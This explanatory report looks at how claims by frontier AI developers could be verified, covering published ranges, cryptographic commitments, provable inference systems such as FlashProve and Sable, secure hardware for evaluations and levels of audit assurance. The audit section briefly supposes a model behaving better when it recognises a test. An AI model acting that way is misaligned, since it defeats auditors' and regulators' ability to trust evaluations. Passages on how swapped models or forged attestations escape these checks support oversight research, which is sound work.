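The simplest method is to publish a less exact figure. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations and discloses only that the total is between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. A regulator can tell that the model is above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A rival that had already estimated the total at between 2 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ learns nothing new from the disclosure.

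The range's endpoints matter. A range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ is just as wide, but the regulator couldn't tell from it whether California's law applied. An endpoint can also mislead readers if the true figure is very close to it, as happened with Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. Giving the speedup as "between 1.5 and 2.5 times" would have revealed about as little to rivals and misled fewer people.

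A developer can also publish an index, which shows growth but hides the absolute amounts. If it sets its first model's compute at 100 and the next model used 2.4 times as much, it publishes 240. But outsiders can combine the index with a range to narrow down the amounts. If both models are between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, the first used at most 4.2 × 10²⁶ and the second at least 2.4 × 10²⁶. A rival that learns one exact figure from a leak or a lawsuit can work out all the others.

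Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company report the share of its internal model use that comes from its internal models, averaged over the month before publication. An average protects the company's plans but hides short bursts. If the share is normally 10 percent and jumps to 80 percent for two days, the average for a 30-day month is still below 15 percent.

They would also let a developer first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to its public models, then publish this after a short delay. Delays work well for facts that soon lose their commercial value, such as the date of a chip delivery, but poorly for warnings, because a danger may cause harm before the public hears of it.

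A range is still an unverified claim by the developer. An auditor who sees the exact figure can confirm the range, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the text of a document now and reveal it later, to one person or to everyone. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint. Changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two documents with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

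1. The developer adds a long random number to the document.
2. It runs both through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint, which fixes the date.
3. Later, it gives an auditor the document and the random number.
4. The auditor runs them through the same function and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If the document held only a compute figure between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, given to two significant digits, there would be 180 possibilities. A rival could compute all 180 fingerprints in less than a second and see which one matched.

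A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the text, but the text may still be false. If a developer wrote that it had tested 500 people when it had tested 50, the fingerprint would still match. A developer could also commit to two versions of a report, one reassuring and one alarming, and later reveal whichever suited it. A public register with one entry per named document would prevent this.

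Commitments would be useful in the dispute between Anthropic and Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee over METR's assessment. If METR had published a fingerprint of the unredacted text on 5 November, MPs who later read that text on Anthropic's premises could confirm for themselves that it was the version METR had finished. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted text for five years, and a fingerprint published at the start would expose any later changes.

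A developer can also fingerprint each passage separately and combine the fingerprints into one, using a structure called a Merkle tree. It could then show a regulator a single redacted paragraph and prove that the paragraph was in the original report, without revealing the rest.

### Proving which model answered

Customers can't see which model answers their requests, so a company could send some to a cheaper model. An evaluator also has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one on sale. To address this, Anthropic built a prototype called FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic idea, in which a company commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response.

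The commitment is a fingerprint of the model's weights. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. To make the proof, the company records the calculations that led to the answer, encodes them as points on mathematical curves, and commits to these points before it can know which ones the checker will examine.

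A false calculation is easy to catch in this form because two different curves of this kind rarely meet. Two different straight lines, for instance, cross at most once, so comparing them at a point picked at random from a million will almost certainly reveal the difference. The checker therefore needs to look at only a small part of the calculation. Random numbers mixed into the points hide the weights.

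Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 processor then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is nearly 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 17 seconds without the weights. Per processor, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model normally, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

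According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, this model's output had been proved only once before, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens by working on 24 requests at once, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

It would still be far too expensive to prove every answer. A company could instead have to prove a random sample, chosen after it had sent the answers. If it had to prove one answer in a thousand at 94 times the normal cost, its computing bill would rise by about 9 percent. The chance of catching a company that swaps models is:

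chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − share of answers that would fail)^(number of proofs)

If a company used a cheaper model for 1 percent of its answers and every swapped answer failed verification, checking 300 proofs would reveal the swap 95 percent of the time.

FlashProve does not yet work that well. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. It confirms that the token was the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. A cheaper model will often choose the same token. If it did so 80 percent of the time, only a fifth of the swapped answers would fail the check, and it would take about 1,500 proofs to have the same chance of catching the company.

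Honest answers can also fail a check. Computers normally run models with rounded decimals, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. FlashProve therefore proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Anthropic's tests on two sets of text, this version's preferred token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. If the company served the 16-bit model, these honest mismatches would hide the swapped answers in the example above, which would cause failures in only 0.2 percent of checks.

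The company could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its customers. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply against a looser standard, which should accept more honest mismatches but may also accept more substitutions.

Solberg lists further limits. Anthropic tested windows of only 1,024 tokens, much shorter than many real conversations. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models often make between likely tokens. If a company cuts a reply short, it will still pass the proof check as a complete but shorter reply. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its computer-checked protocol and the running program all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

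### Two rival designs

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost about six cents. But Sable too requires the company to serve a whole-number version of the model, which chose the same token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. It also isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so a developer with a closed model couldn't use Sable.

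In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to proving a stand-in for the model because companies don't run the stand-in. Song's design leaves the normal model in place, checks a random sample of its calculations and allows for rounding errors. This weakens the guarantees. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens in every answer, and still pass. Lowering that limit from half to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song argues that companies are more likely to cheat in bulk, for example by sending a whole request to a cheaper model.

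Until someone combines Sable's strictness with hidden weights and ordinary serving, customers of closed developers will have to accept some gap in what they can verify. For an evaluator, an imperfect proof may be enough. METR could record a model's fingerprint during testing, and customers could later check that the company was serving a model with the same fingerprint. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests is usually separate from the model, so it would need its own commitment.

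None of these proofs shows that a model is safe or what data it learned from. They also can't show that a developer has no other models. Constantin mentions that regulators might use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models, but they would first have to know how many chips the provider had and account for each chip's time.

### Secure hardware

An evaluator may want to run its own tests on a model, while the developer fears that the weights will leak. The evaluator may also want to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them. Confidential computing offers both sides some protection, because a secure processor keeps the data it is working on encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it.

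A test could work like this:

1. The two sides inspect and agree on a test program, including what results it may send out.
2. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signed fingerprint, then send the keys that decrypt the weights and the questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

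Anthropic has worked on this kind of system with the security company Irregular, mainly to protect model weights and users' data. In Anthropic's design, a key server determines which environments count as trusted. Anthropic has said that it is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the trusted code and run independent key servers. This would matter to evaluators because, if the developer alone controls the key server and approves the code, evaluators still have to trust the developer to run the agreed test.

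Secure hardware is much faster than a cryptographic proof because the processor only has to do the normal calculation and sign the result. But Song says everyone depends on the chip maker's keys and software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as its power use. Song also says the method works only on certain processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

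Physical access is an even bigger problem, because the developer or its cloud provider usually has possession of the machine. In 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from secure Intel processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could forge the signature on a test that never ran. An evaluator could reduce this risk by using a machine in a building that neither side controls.

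A fixed test program also limits what the evaluator can discover. Investigators often find the most interesting behaviour by following up a strange answer, and they can't do that if each new question needs the developer's approval. The two sides would still have to agree on which results may leave the machine, much as they now argue over redactions.

### Levels of audit assurance

Some questions require a person to read documents and interview staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to non-public information check developers' claims about safety and security. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, auditors get more access and examine more of the company (DeepLearning.AI, *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*).

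Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations that developers already allow, according to Fortune (2026). Brundage and colleagues consider Level 1 a baseline and Level 2 a near-term goal. The top level is what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) describe as "treaty-grade" verification, which would have to satisfy countries that don't trust each other.

The levels would make it harder for a company to use the same word for a two-week test and a year-long investigation. They also address what Brundage calls the "Volkswagen problem". In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A developer could likewise prepare a special version of a model for its auditors, and a model might itself behave better when it recognises a test. An audit that relies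 on what the company chooses to show can't rule this out.

Brundage had worked on the same problem in 2020, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, written with dozens of co-authors. They wanted developers to make claims precise enough for outsiders to check, and suggested ten ways to help, including outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared incident reports, secure hardware and exact measurement of compute. For audits, they recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund them. The 2026 proposal goes much further by specifying kinds of audit and setting a minimum.

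Progress on the other ideas has been uneven. AI processors with secure hardware are now on sale, which was not true in 2020. But in 2025, only two of 13 companies earned the transparency index's point for disclosing compute.

The public would still have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, as it does when an auditor checks a company's accounts. A high level of assurance would mean the auditor had seen enough to find a problem, but it wouldn't guarantee that the auditor was willing to report one.

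### Which disputes could these methods settle?

| Disputed question | Method that could help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Do customers get the model that evaluators tested? | Provable inference | Whether the tests covered the right dangers |
| Did a training run exceed 10²⁶ operations? | A published range, confirmed by an auditor | Whether the auditor saw every data centre |
| Has a company changed a report since it finished it? | Cryptographic commitment | Whether the report was true in the first place |
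| Did a model really earn its score on a secret test? | Secure hardware | Whether the score predicts behaviour outside the test |
| Is AI doubling the speed of a company's research? | An audit with deep access | How to weigh evidence that points in different directions |

Quantities are hard to verify because a company can commit to accurate records for one data centre and leave out another. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers at the verification workshop also discussed analogue sensors and recomputation. A sensor could measure a data centre's electricity use without relying on the developer's software, and an inspector could rerun a small part of a calculation to see whether it gave the recorded result. Neither method would reveal a data centre that the inspector didn't know about.

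The speed of research is the hardest of these questions. Anthropic could commit to the test scores of its unreleased models and prove, without revealing the scores, that METR's formula gives a speed-up of 1.9. But METR has already published those scores, and nobody disputed the arithmetic. The uncertainty came from assumptions, such as how difficult the tests were.

METR also had to decide how much to believe the researchers it interviewed, who gave different explanations. A commitment could prove that METR hadn't changed its interview notes, and secure hardware could let another evaluator count how often staff used AI, but neither could establish how fast the same people would have worked without AI. A second team with the same access could make its own estimate. If the two teams disagreed, readers would at least learn how much the answer depended on judgement.
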